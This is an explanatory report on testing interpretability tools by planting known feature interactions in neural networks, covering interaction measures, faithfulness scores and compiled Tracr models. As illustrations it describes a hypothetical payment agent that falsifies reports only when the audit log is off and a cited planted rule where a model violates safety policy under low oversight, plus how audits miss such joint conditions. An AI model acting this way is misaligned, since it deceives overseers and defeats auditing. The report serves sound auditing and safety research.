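# Planting known nonlinear interactions in models to test whether interpretability tools detect them

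## Why interpretability tools are tested on models with known contents

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs. Its tools matter to auditors, who must decide whether a model is safe to use but can't tell from its code, because its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. The tools also need to be checked, which is difficult on an ordinary network because nobody knows the right answer. One remedy is to plant a known mechanism in a model and see whether a tool finds it. The mechanism can be an interaction, in which two or more features have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are easy to miss, and an auditor who misses one may approve a dangerous model.

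### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear step to each sum (often replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes the results on. The nonlinear step makes interactions possible. Without it, the layers would amount to one large weighted sum, in which each input's contribution would not depend on the others.

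Current language models use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a set of parts that read from and write to a shared channel. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. Parts called attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. Blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) update each list separately.

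A feature is a property of the input, or a variable inside the model, that the model uses in its computation. For example, a feature could be that a request mentions a bank transfer, or it could be an internal count of open brackets. Researchers first looked for internal features in single neurons, which are entries in a layer's list of activations, and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis proposes that this happens because a model stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so each feature is a direction across many entries and the directions overlap. For large language models, this remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

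A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. For instance, small transformers learn to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B they predict C. This takes two attention heads working together. The first adds a record of the previous token to each token's list of numbers. The second, at the final B, attends to the token whose record matches B, which is C.

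### What four kinds of tool claim to do

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Some methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. LIME fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and SHAP divides the prediction among the features. These scores only show which inputs matter, and different methods can disagree about the same prediction. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, observed that the most popular methods score features one at a time. Given the phrase "not good", such a method scores "not" and "good" separately, but doesn't show the interaction in which "not" reverses the effect of "good".

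Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" with some of its internal values replaced by those it computed for the same sentence about Italy. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, those values carried information about the country. This is causal evidence, but only about what differs between the two prompts, so it doesn't show which parts of the model determine that the answer should be a city. Automated methods repeat the operation over a model's connections and discard those that make little difference, leaving a candidate circuit. Because every patch requires a run of the model, faster versions estimate the effects from gradients, but Barez and colleagues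 warn that these estimates may not fully capture interactions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo superposition by rewriting a model's internal values as a sum of a few active features. It learns a dictionary of directions D and coefficients z such that the internal values h ≈ Dz, with most of z equal to zero. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. These directions are claimed to be the units in which the model stores information, but the evidence is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Retraining an SAE from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the same features. An SAE also describes values at only one place in the network, not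 how the next layer combines them.

Transcoders are meant to capture that combining step. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so that it can stand in for the layer, usually an MLP block. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later layers. Researchers can use one to replace all the MLP blocks and trace, for a single prompt, which features feed into which others. This is the most ambitious of the four claims, because the resulting graph is supposed to show the steps of the computation. However, the tracing holds the attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain how they arose. Barez and colleagues also note that when every MLP block in an 18-layer model was replaced, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

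### The ground-truth problem

To score an interpretability tool's output, a tester needs ground truth, a known answer to compare it with, and an ordinary trained network has none. An explanation, such as a tidy circuit with a sensible label on every part, can look right without being faithful (describing the steps the model actually takes). Sharkey and colleagues say convincing explanations are hard to distinguish from faithful ones, and list some that later proved false. In one case, people interpreted the same internal direction in a language model quite differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Carelessness isn't the only cause of such problems. For small networks that had learned certain algebraic operations, researchers proposed a detailed explanation, then a rival whose proponents found the first incomplete, then a third whose proponents found both incomplete.

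The usual substitute for ground truth is a faithfulness score. A tester keeps the proposed circuit, replaces the signals outside it with values from other inputs, averages or zeros, and measures how closely the output still matches the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score is higher for the better of two circuits of equal size, where "better" meant reproducing more of the intact model's answers on fresh prompts. On four language model tasks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. The choice of replacement values could greatly change this error rate. Among edited versions of a published circuit for comparing years, it was 4.4 percent with values from other prompts and 53.4 percent with zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute part of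 the error to the replacement itself, which changes the inputs to the components under study.

The study's own test measures behaviour, so a circuit could pass it and still work differently from the model. This makes the finding more damaging to the faithfulness score, because the score fails at a task easier than identifying a mechanism.

Audits that look only at a model's answers have the same problem. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) examined whether language models treat people with a particular combination of identities differently than each identity alone would predict. When a statistical method flags such a combination in real answers, researchers cannot tell from those answers whether the flag is correct.

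### Planting as a controlled test

Rahul and colleagues dealt with this by building datasets whose contents they chose. Some had no interactions, so any interaction a method flagged was a false positive. Others had interactions of known size, so the researchers could count how many a method recovered. A planted interaction is one that a tester has put into a model or its answers in this way.

The test measures a tool's detection rate, which is the share of planted interactions it reports, and its false alarms, which are interactions it reports that the model does not contain. If a tester plants 20 interactions and a tool reports 25, including 15 of the planted ones, the detection rate is 75 percent, with five misses and ten false alarms. Testers need both figures because a tool could detect every planted interaction by reporting every possible pair, or avoid false alarms by reporting nothing.

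The same logic applies to the inside of a network. A tester can compute a network's weights from a written program, or train a network to follow a chosen rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models, each to answer yes or no according to a decision tree over one to four of ten named input fields. They kept only models that got more than 95 percent of validation examples right, so they knew which fields and thresholds determined the answers. In one of their illustrative rules, the model agrees to violate a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

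Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on such models is informative about real ones, because a tool that struggles in a simplified and favourable setting is unlikely to manage a real audit. In their tests, neither SAEs nor circuit tracing reliably helped predict the models' decisions. The argument seems sound as a rule of thumb, though brief extra training might store a rule in a form that some tools handle unusually badly. Success is harder to generalise from, because, as Sharkey and colleagues caution, relying on toy models can favour methods that do not generalise to the settings that matter for safety.

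### Why a check of each condition alone finds nothing

In a hypothetical case, a company has an AI agent that makes payments and writes a daily report on them. The agent falsifies the report only when both the audit log is off and the payee is new. Either condition alone is harmless, since logs go down for maintenance and every business acquires new payees.

| | Audit log on | Audit log off |
|---|---|---|
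| Known payee | Honest report | Honest report |
| New payee | Honest report | False report |

An auditor starts with the log on and a known payee, then changes one thing at a time. The report is honest when only the log is turned off, and honest when only the payee is new. Neither change appears to make the report dishonest, but the auditor has not tested the cell of the table that matters, where the log is off and the payee is new.

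Random sampling does not help much. If each condition holds in one payment in a hundred, independently of the other, both hold in one in ten thousand, and a sample of 1,000 payments has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Testing all the combinations works for two conditions, but the number of tests grows quickly because 20 conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The hard part is finding the first false report. An auditor who already had one could identify both conditions by changing one at a time, because undoing either would make the report honest.

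Experimenters faced this problem long before neural networks. Tsang and colleagues trace the remedy to agricultural trials in nineteenth-century England that tested every combination of several conditions. Many researchers still preferred to investigate one question at a time, and in the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only testing conditions in combination gives information about interactions.

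An interpretability tool might spare the auditor the search by finding the mechanism inside the model, but only if the tool can detect joint effects. Activation patching that changes one component at a time, on prompts where the agent behaves well, can repeat the auditor's mistake inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe a related danger with a hypothetical audit that finds "no deception circuit" after covering 30 percent of a model's computations. A tool that can't detect interactions could examine all of the computations and still give the same false reassurance.

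### Features, interaction and form

By planting interactions in a model, researchers can test whether a tool finds the features involved, whether it reports that they interact, and whether it describes how. In the payment example, a tool has found the features if it lists the state of the log and the newness of the payee among the influences on the report. That list would also fit two unrelated faults. A tool that links the log and the payee as a pair has reported the interaction, but the auditor still does not know whether the false report occurs when both conditions hold or when exactly one does. To describe the interaction's form, the tool must tie the false report to "log off and payee new".

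The research literature separates these achievements, under various names. Tsang and colleagues treat detecting an interaction and interpreting it as different objectives with different methods. Zhong and colleagues score the fields that a tool's user names separately from the accuracy of the user's predictions, because naming the fields takes much less information than predicting accurately. A full tree over four fields has 15 branching points, each of which can have its own threshold.

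A method can report an interaction without describing how it works. Many methods express an interaction as a single number. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, showed that an OR rule with both inputs on and an AND rule with one input off can receive the same number, although their logic is opposite. In the OR case, each input makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND case, the missing input prevents the other from having an effect. In Oh's tests on synthetic functions, interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases, while a method designed to label how each feature acts identified them about three-quarters of the time.

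A high score on one question therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. An attribution tool could name both features in every planted model without ever indicating that they work together, and a tester who scored only the names would give it full marks. The meaning of a score depends heavily on the testbed, which is the set of models with ground truth and the rules for scoring tools on them. By the end of this report, a reader should be able to judge which of the three questions a published detection rate answers, whether its testbed could have exposed false alarms, and how much an auditor can conclude when a tool finds nothing.

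## When two features interact

In the payment example, the effect of turning off the audit log depends on whether the payee is new. To score tools, a tester must express that dependence as a number, which varies with choices that are easy to leave unstated.

### The second difference

Let x₁ = 1 when the log is off, x₂ = 1 when the payee is new, and f(x₁, x₂) = 1 when the report is false. Turning off the log has the effect f(1,1) − f(0,1) with a new payee and f(1,0) − f(0,0) with a known one. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the second difference:

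f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For the payment agent this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. It is zero when the two features' joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

Epidemiologists also use the second difference to measure interaction. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to a lung cancer dataset in which the risk was 0.11 percent for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. If the separate effects simply added, the risk with both would be 1.51 percent. The actual risk is 2.99 percentage points higher, and that gap is the second difference.

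Many features have more than two values. Two such features don't interact if f is a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂), because the second difference is then zero for any two values of each feature. For a smooth function, the equivalent test is the mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how quickly the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ increases. It is 1 for the product x₁x₂ and 0 for x₁² + x₂³. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, connect the two definitions by dividing the second difference over the corners of a small rectangle by the rectangle's area, which approximates the derivative.

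The mixed derivative can miss interactions in the many real networks that use ReLU, a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are 1 and equals 0 at the other three corners, so its second difference is 1. But its graph is two flat pieces joined at a fold, and the mixed derivative is zero on both pieces. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid this problem by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation before differentiating.

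To measure a third-order interaction, the tester computes the second difference of x₁ and x₂ with x₃ on and subtracts the same difference with x₃ off, which takes eight evaluations of f. For k features it takes 2ᵏ evaluations, each added if an even number of the features are off and subtracted otherwise. The survey by Tsang and colleagues gives the matching definition for features of any kind, under which k features interact if f cannot be written as a sum of k functions that each ignore a different one of them.

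### AND, OR and XOR

The logical rules AND, OR, and XOR show how much interactions can differ. AND outputs 1 when both features are on, OR outputs 1 when at least one is on, and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one is on. The last two columns of the table assume that all four input combinations are equally likely.

| | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Second difference | Main effect of each feature | Interaction's share of variance |
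|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The main effect of x₁ is its average effect over the two values of x₂. In AND, turning on x₁ adds 0 when x₂ is off and 1 when x₂ is on, an average of 1/2. In OR the two effects are 1 and 0, which also average 1/2, and in XOR they are 1 and −1, which average 0.

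To find the share of variance, recode each feature as s = −1 for off and s = 1 for on. Any function of two on/off features can then be written as

f = mean + (m₁/2)s₁ + (m₂/2)s₂ + (D/4)s₁s₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the main effects and D is the second difference. With equally likely inputs the last three terms are uncorrelated, so each contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance. For AND and OR, all three contribute 1/16, and the interaction's share is a third. For XOR, the first two contribute nothing and the interaction contributes 1/4, which is all the variance there is.

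This way of dividing up a function is called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) recommend it in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* because it counts as interaction only the variance that single features can't explain. They also point out that, under this method, AND and OR have the same interaction with opposite signs. Both are a half-strength XOR with main effects added.

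XOR is therefore hard to detect with any tool that ranks features by their average effects, because each XOR feature scores zero, the same as a feature the model ignores. Searching for pairs afterwards doesn't help if the search covers only features that passed the first ranking. Lengerich and colleagues describe a popular restriction of this kind, which considers an interaction only if its features already appear as main effects.

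Explaining one prediction at a time can fail too. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR and applied Integrated Gradients, which scores each feature by adding up the output's sensitivity to it along a straight path from a baseline input to the input being explained. With (0,0) as the baseline, the features received the same scores at (0,0) and (1,1). The scores must sum to the change in output from the baseline, which is zero for both inputs. At (1,1) the two features play identical roles, so their scores are equal and must both be zero.

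An auditor who changes one feature at a time would still see that both features in XOR matter, because flipping either one always changes the output. The same test misses AND if it starts from (0,0), where neither flip changes the output. Ranking pairs instead of single features can still miss interactions among three features. If the output is 1 when an odd number of three features are on, the second difference of any pair is −2 with the third feature off and 2 with it on, so every pair also averages zero.

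All this assumes balanced inputs. If each feature is instead on independently in 1 percent of cases, as in the payment example, the second differences stay the same, but the interaction's share of variance rises to 98 percent for AND and falls to 2 percent for XOR. Because x₂ is almost always off, XOR is nearly the same as x₁ alone, and x₁ has a main effect of 0.98. In AND, its main effect shrinks to 0.01. A planted XOR is therefore a hard test only if the inputs are close to balanced, and a planted AND becomes harder to find as its conditions become rarer.

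### The output scale

A model that answers yes or no usually computes an unbounded score, the logit, and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Suppose the logit is −6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂. Each feature adds 4 to the logit regardless of the other's value, so the two don't interact on that scale. They do interact on the probability scale, because how much one feature changes p depends on the value of the other.

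| | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −6 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The curve that converts logits to probabilities is almost flat at −6 and steep around 0, so raising the logit from −6 to −2 adds 0.12 to the probability, while raising it from −2 to 2 adds 0.76. On the probability scale this is close to AND, and rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 makes it exactly AND.

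The choice of scale can reverse an interaction's sign. In VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer data, asbestos alone multiplies the risk by 6.1 and smoking alone by 8.6, so independent multiplication would predict a factor of about 53 for both. The actual factor is 40.9, which makes the interaction negative on the multiplicative scale, although it is positive on the additive scale. If both exposures have some effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, and VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting an interaction "on some scale" is relatively uninteresting.

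Some interactions remain under any reasonable change of the output's scale. Others are removable, meaning that some change of scale makes the features' effects add. In 1978 the psychologist Geoff Loftus explained why an interaction is removable when the effects do not cross over. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that such interactions do not support unambiguous conclusions about hidden psychological processes. For two on/off features, the interaction is removable if each feature raises the output whatever the other's value. XOR's interaction is not removable, because x₁ raises the output when x₂ is off and lowers it when x₂ is on. An exact AND is not removable either, because each feature has zero effect when the other is off, and a zero effect stays zero on every scale. But a trained network seldom produces effects of exactly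 zero, so its version of AND may well be removable.

The right scale depends on the question. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group and from 4 to 10 percent in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both, but treating a hundred people cures three more in the first group and six more in the second. Similarly, an auditor worried about how often an agent will falsify reports has reason to look at probabilities. A researcher who wants to know what the network computes has more reason to look at logits, because the last layer produces them by addition. For the model above, a tool that reads logits should report no interaction, and a tool that reads probabilities should report a strong one. Unless the testbed's ground truth specifies the scale, it will score one of these correct answers as wrong.

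### The baseline and the list of features

The 0 and 1 in the second difference stand for two values of each feature, and the result depends on which values we choose. For f = x₁x₂ and the input (2,3), the second difference is 6 against a baseline of (0,0) and 2 against a baseline of (1,1). For on/off features, the choice can't change the size of the second difference, but swapping which state of one feature counts as 1 flips the sign. The payment agent's interaction is 1 when x₁ = 1 means "log off" and −1 when it means "log on".

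The separate effect of each feature also depends on the starting point. The payment rule looks like AND when we start from an honest report with the log on and a known payee, because both conditions must change to make the report false, but it looks like OR when we start from the false report, because undoing either condition is enough to make it honest. Whether two features interact can also depend on other features. For example, in x₁x₂x₃, x₁ and x₂ interact only when x₃ is not zero.

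Even with the inputs fixed, one function can have several descriptions. Lengerich and colleagues show that the products in a model can absorb its main effects without changing any prediction. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ looks like two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which looks like a pure product.

This has misled researchers who planted interactions. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of whether random forests, which are collections of decision trees, learn interactions between genetic variants. That study generated its data from five formulas with names such as "interaction only", "redundant" and "synergistic". When Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the formulas with the functional ANOVA, four of the five had equally strong interactions, and the main effects in "synergistic" were three times as large as those in "interaction only".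 The original results seemed to show that random forests learn interactions poorly. Lengerich and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the forests favour interactions whose features also have strong main effects.

Whether two features interact depends most of all on which features are listed. Suppose the payment agent has an internal feature z that is 1 when the log is off and the payee is new. The false report depends on z alone, so the agent's internal features don't interact at this stage. The interaction is in the earlier step that computes z from x₁ and x₂. A tester has to decide in advance whether a tool that identifies z and labels it correctly has found the planted interaction.

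Whether continuous features interact can depend on how they are represented. The product x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so written in terms of the sum and difference of the original features, it has no interaction, only a separate squared term for each. A neural network's internal features may be directions in a space of activations, so two tools that choose different directions can disagree about whether anything interacts and both be right.

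### Correlation, superposition and curvature

Correlation is a relationship between inputs, while an interaction is a relationship between inputs and an output. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) note in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that neither implies the other, but correlation makes interactions harder to identify. If the log were off exactly when the payee was new, AND and OR would give the same output on every payment, and only an artificial input meeting just one of the two conditions could distinguish AND from OR.

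Under superposition, reading one feature also picks up some of another, so the reading might be x₁ + 0.3x₂ instead of x₁. The second difference of this reading is 1.3 − 1 − 0.3 + 0 = 0, so the extra term is an error but not an interaction. The next nonlinear step can turn it into one. For example, ReLU(x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 1) is 0.3 when both features are on and zero otherwise. This interaction is real in the sense that it affects the model's output, even if nobody planted it.

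A model can be nonlinear in a single variable without containing an interaction. If risk grows with the square of a payment's size, for example, the effect of size can still be the same for every payee. This kind of curvature is easy to confuse with an interaction when features are correlated. If x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, then x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal too, and it may be impossible to tell from data alone which one a model has learned.

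### The main measures

Most interaction measures start from a function v(S), the model's output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others are absent. In the table below, the input is (1,1) and an absent feature takes the value 0. Integrated Hessians needs a smooth function, so its calculation uses x₁x₂ for AND, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for XOR.

| Measure | AND | OR | XOR |
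|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Möbius coefficient, each feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Möbius coefficient, pair | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Fourier coefficient, each feature | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Fourier coefficient, pair | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index, pair | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, each feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, pair | 1 | −1 | −2 |
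| Integrated Hessians, each feature with itself | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Hessians, pair (counted twice) | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, is the average change a feature makes to the output when features are added one at a time in every possible order. The table shows the limits of scoring features individually, since AND and OR get the same values and XOR gets only zeros.

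**Möbius coefficients** are the numbers in front of each term when the function is a polynomial in on/off features, such as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ for XOR. The coefficient of a set S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For a pair, this is the second difference with every other feature absent.

**Fourier coefficients** describe the function by parities, that is, by whether an even or odd number of features in a set are on. The coefficient of S is the average of v(T) over all sets T, with a minus sign whenever T shares an odd number of features with S. For a pair, it is a quarter of the second difference averaged over all settings of the other features. Squaring the coefficients gives the shares of variance calculated earlier. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to search for interactions among roughly a thousand words or sentences in a language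 model's input. It uses Fourier rather than Möbius coefficients because an earlier search based on Möbius coefficients amplified noise and failed in practice. A Möbius coefficient for five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages errors out.

**The Shapley interaction index** is also an average of second differences. With n features in total, the second difference computed with a set T of t other features present gets the weight

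t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the **Shapley–Taylor index**, which is designed so that the scores for single features and pairs add up to the total change in output. In its pairwise version, a single feature's score is its effect when all other features are absent. Each second difference taken with t other features present has a weight of 2/n divided by the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1, where n is the total number of features.

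The Shapley–Taylor index and the Shapley interaction index agree on pairs when no larger group of features interacts, but can differ sharply when one does. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair c/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c from a term whose coefficient is c. In a majority vote of three features, any two behave like AND when the third is off and like OR when it is on. The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally, so their opposite interactions cancel and every pair gets zero, whereas the Shapley–Taylor index gives every pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zeros a defect, although zero is the correct average of the two cases.

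*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the standard requirements, such as giving zero to a feature with no influence, determine a unique score for single features but not for interactions, so each interaction index adds a further requirement. The paper's own index uses the coefficients of the polynomial of a chosen maximum order that best approximates v. A tester who plants an interaction of order three and scores tools on pairs therefore needs to say which index gives the expected scores.

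**Integrated Hessians** applies Integrated Gradients twice, to find how much one feature's value affects another's score. For an input x and a baseline b, the result for a pair is

Γ₁₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ dα dβ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1 and the derivative taken at the point b + αβ(x − b). For x₁x₂ the derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral is 1/4. The pair counts twice, as Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, so it receives half of the total, and the other half goes to the features' scores with themselves. Janizek and colleagues call those self-scores main effects, which is a different use of the term, since in x₁x₂ neither feature does anything alone. The answer also depends on how the model behaves between the corners. The function x₁x₂³ matches AND at all four, but its pair score is 3/16.

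A pair of features can have a negative interaction score and still raise the output. In OR, the two features together raise it from 0 to 1, and the interaction is negative only because their separate effects add up to 2. Tsang and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that second differences are suitable for detecting an interaction but misleading as a measure of its contribution. In their sentiment example, the pair "bad" and "awful" has a positive second difference, although both words make the review more negative. Tsang and colleagues instead measure the contribution as v(pair) − v(nothing), which is 1 for both AND and OR. This measure would not work for detection, because it is 0 for XOR.

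### What "absent" means

A model normally needs a value for every input, so each measure needs a substitute for an absent feature. Kang and colleagues replace words with a mask token in a language model. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a word's internal representation to zero in a language model, and use the feature's average in the training data for a house-price model. Integrated Hessians also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the input, which is reasonable for a price but hard to interpret for a log that is halfway off.

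Another option is to draw replacement values from real data. Oh notes that drawing them without regard to the remaining features can create unrealistic combinations and force the model to extrapolate. Drawing them from similar cases avoids this but changes what the test measures, because the replacements then depend on the features that were kept.

In the payment example, whether a tool can find the interaction depends on how the tester represents an absent feature. A log is either on or off, and neither state naturally means "absent". If the tester represents absence by "log on" and "known payee", the false report gets an interaction of 1. If the tester represents a missing log as "log off", removing that feature changes nothing in the false report, where the log is already off. Every second difference involving the log is then zero, so the tool reports no interaction even though the model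 was built to have one.

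## How a known interaction is put into a model

A tester can know a planted model at three levels of detail. The first is its input-output function, such as the four-cell table for the payment agent. The second is the algorithm that computes this function. The agent might look up the log and the payee as a pair, or it might answer two yes-or-no questions and combine the answers. The third is the location of each step, meaning the attention heads, neurons or directions that carry it out. The function is enough to score a tool that uses only inputs and outputs, but the tester also needs the location to score a proposed circuit. Planting methods differ in how much of this knowledge they guarantee, and methods that guarantee more tend to produce less natural networks.

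### Compiling a program into weights

The surest way to put a known interaction into a network is to calculate the network's weights from a written program instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 to express what transformers compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each token, and a program builds new variables with two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation calculates a value from other variables at the same token. A select-aggregate operation moves information between tokens. Its selector marks the pairs of tokens that meet a condition, and its aggregate step averages a variable over the marked tokens. The compiler turns elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate operations into attention heads.

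Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, used Tracr to compile a rule small enough to follow by hand: answer yes wherever the previous token is a and the current token is b. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(position is one place back), token)
answer   = (previous is "a") and (token is "b")
```

Tracr first turns the program into a graph that runs from the tokens and their positions, through `previous`, to `answer`. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. Next, it translates each operation into a block of the network.

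For `previous`, the block is an attention head. The head scores every pair of tokens and turns each token's scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Tracr sets the weights so that the token one place back scores 1, a marker at the start of the sequence scores 1/2, and everything else scores 0. A token with no match therefore attends to the marker. Tracr then multiplies every score by 100. In the input `a a b`, the scores for the final `b` are 100 for the second `a`, 50 for the marker and 0 for the rest. Shares are proportional to e raised to the score, so almost all the attention goes to the second `a`, and the head copies its value into `previous`.

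For `answer`, the block is an MLP that works as a lookup table. Its first layer has a unit for every pair of values. The unit for "previous a, current b" can compute ReLU(p + c − 1), where p is 1 if the previous token is a and c is 1 if the current token is b. This unit therefore outputs 1 only when both are true. The second layer gives it a weight of 1 and gives the units for the other three pairs a weight of 0.

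In the last three steps, Tracr places each block in a layer after the blocks it depends on, gives each variable its own directions in the shared channel, at right angles to those of every other variable, and fills in the weight matrices. For the input "a a b", the finished network outputs "no, no, yes".

Lžičař also compiled a second version, which computes "previous is a" and "current is b" as separate variables before combining them. The two networks gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens. Only the second has an internal feature for "previous is a", which no test of the outputs could reveal but which the tester knows about from having written the program.

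### Which operations create interactions

The four second-layer weights in the lookup table are the values f(0,0), f(1,0), f(0,1) and f(1,1) used in the second difference. A tester can therefore turn AND into OR or XOR by changing those weights, and knows the exact size of the interaction. The table grows quickly, since two variables with ten values each need 100 units. For three or more variables, Tracr nests two-variable steps, which allows interactions of any order but splits each interaction across several steps.

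Attention creates interactions because each attention score depends on products of a variable at one token and a variable at another. For example, a selector can mark the tokens whose value equals the current token's value. With two binary variables, this comparison outputs 1 for (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 otherwise, which is the negation of XOR. So a program that only compares tokens can contain an interaction as hard to detect as XOR, even if its writer never thought of the comparison as an interaction.

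A single attention head is less flexible when combining two conditions. Lindner and colleagues show that adding the scores of two selectors gives AND. Tokens that meet both conditions score 2, the others score at most 1, and giving the marker a score of 3/2 separates them. The same sum fails for OR because tokens that meet one condition score 1 while tokens that meet both score 2, so after the scores are multiplied by 100, nearly all the attention goes to the tokens that meet both. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other choice of weights solves the problem when the variables have separate directions. Tracr avoids the issue by not allowing combined selectors, so a programmer must first merge the variables in an MLP. An OR may therefore take more steps in a compiled network than the corresponding AND.

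### What compiled networks lack

Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and there is no superposition because every variable has its own directions in every layer. The variables also line up with individual entries of the activation vector, so a tool could succeed just by reading those entries. RASP programs return definite answers, so they can't represent a feature that only makes some next word more likely. This excludes many of the graded interactions on the logit scale that a language model could contain.

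Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition by training a matrix that squeezes a compiled network's shared channel into fewer dimensions. For a program that calculates the fraction of earlier tokens equal to x, this reduced the network from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. The compressed network for a sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same values as the original's. It stored each token's target position as a single number instead of as one of several on/off entries, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar", since tools may exploit features of these models that real ones lack.

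The supply of programs also limits what testers can plant. Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer used language models to generate RASP programs for TracrBench, which they published in 2024. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that TracrBench contains 121 programs.

### Newer ways of writing weights

Newer compilers cover more kinds of network. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, use a gate made of two ReLU units:

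[z ≥ θ] = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

A threshold gate, written [z ≥ θ], outputs 1 if the whole number z is at least θ and 0 otherwise. If z counts how many of k features are on, then θ = k gives AND and θ = 1 gives OR. XOR of two features takes two gates, [z ≥ 1] − [z ≥ 2]. Chawla and Dhiman used these gates to build a small story generator into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5. One step in their circuit is an AND of 63 inputs. They know the arithmetic and location of every step, but the generator learned its rules by training, so compiling it did not provide a readable algorithm against which to check an explanation.

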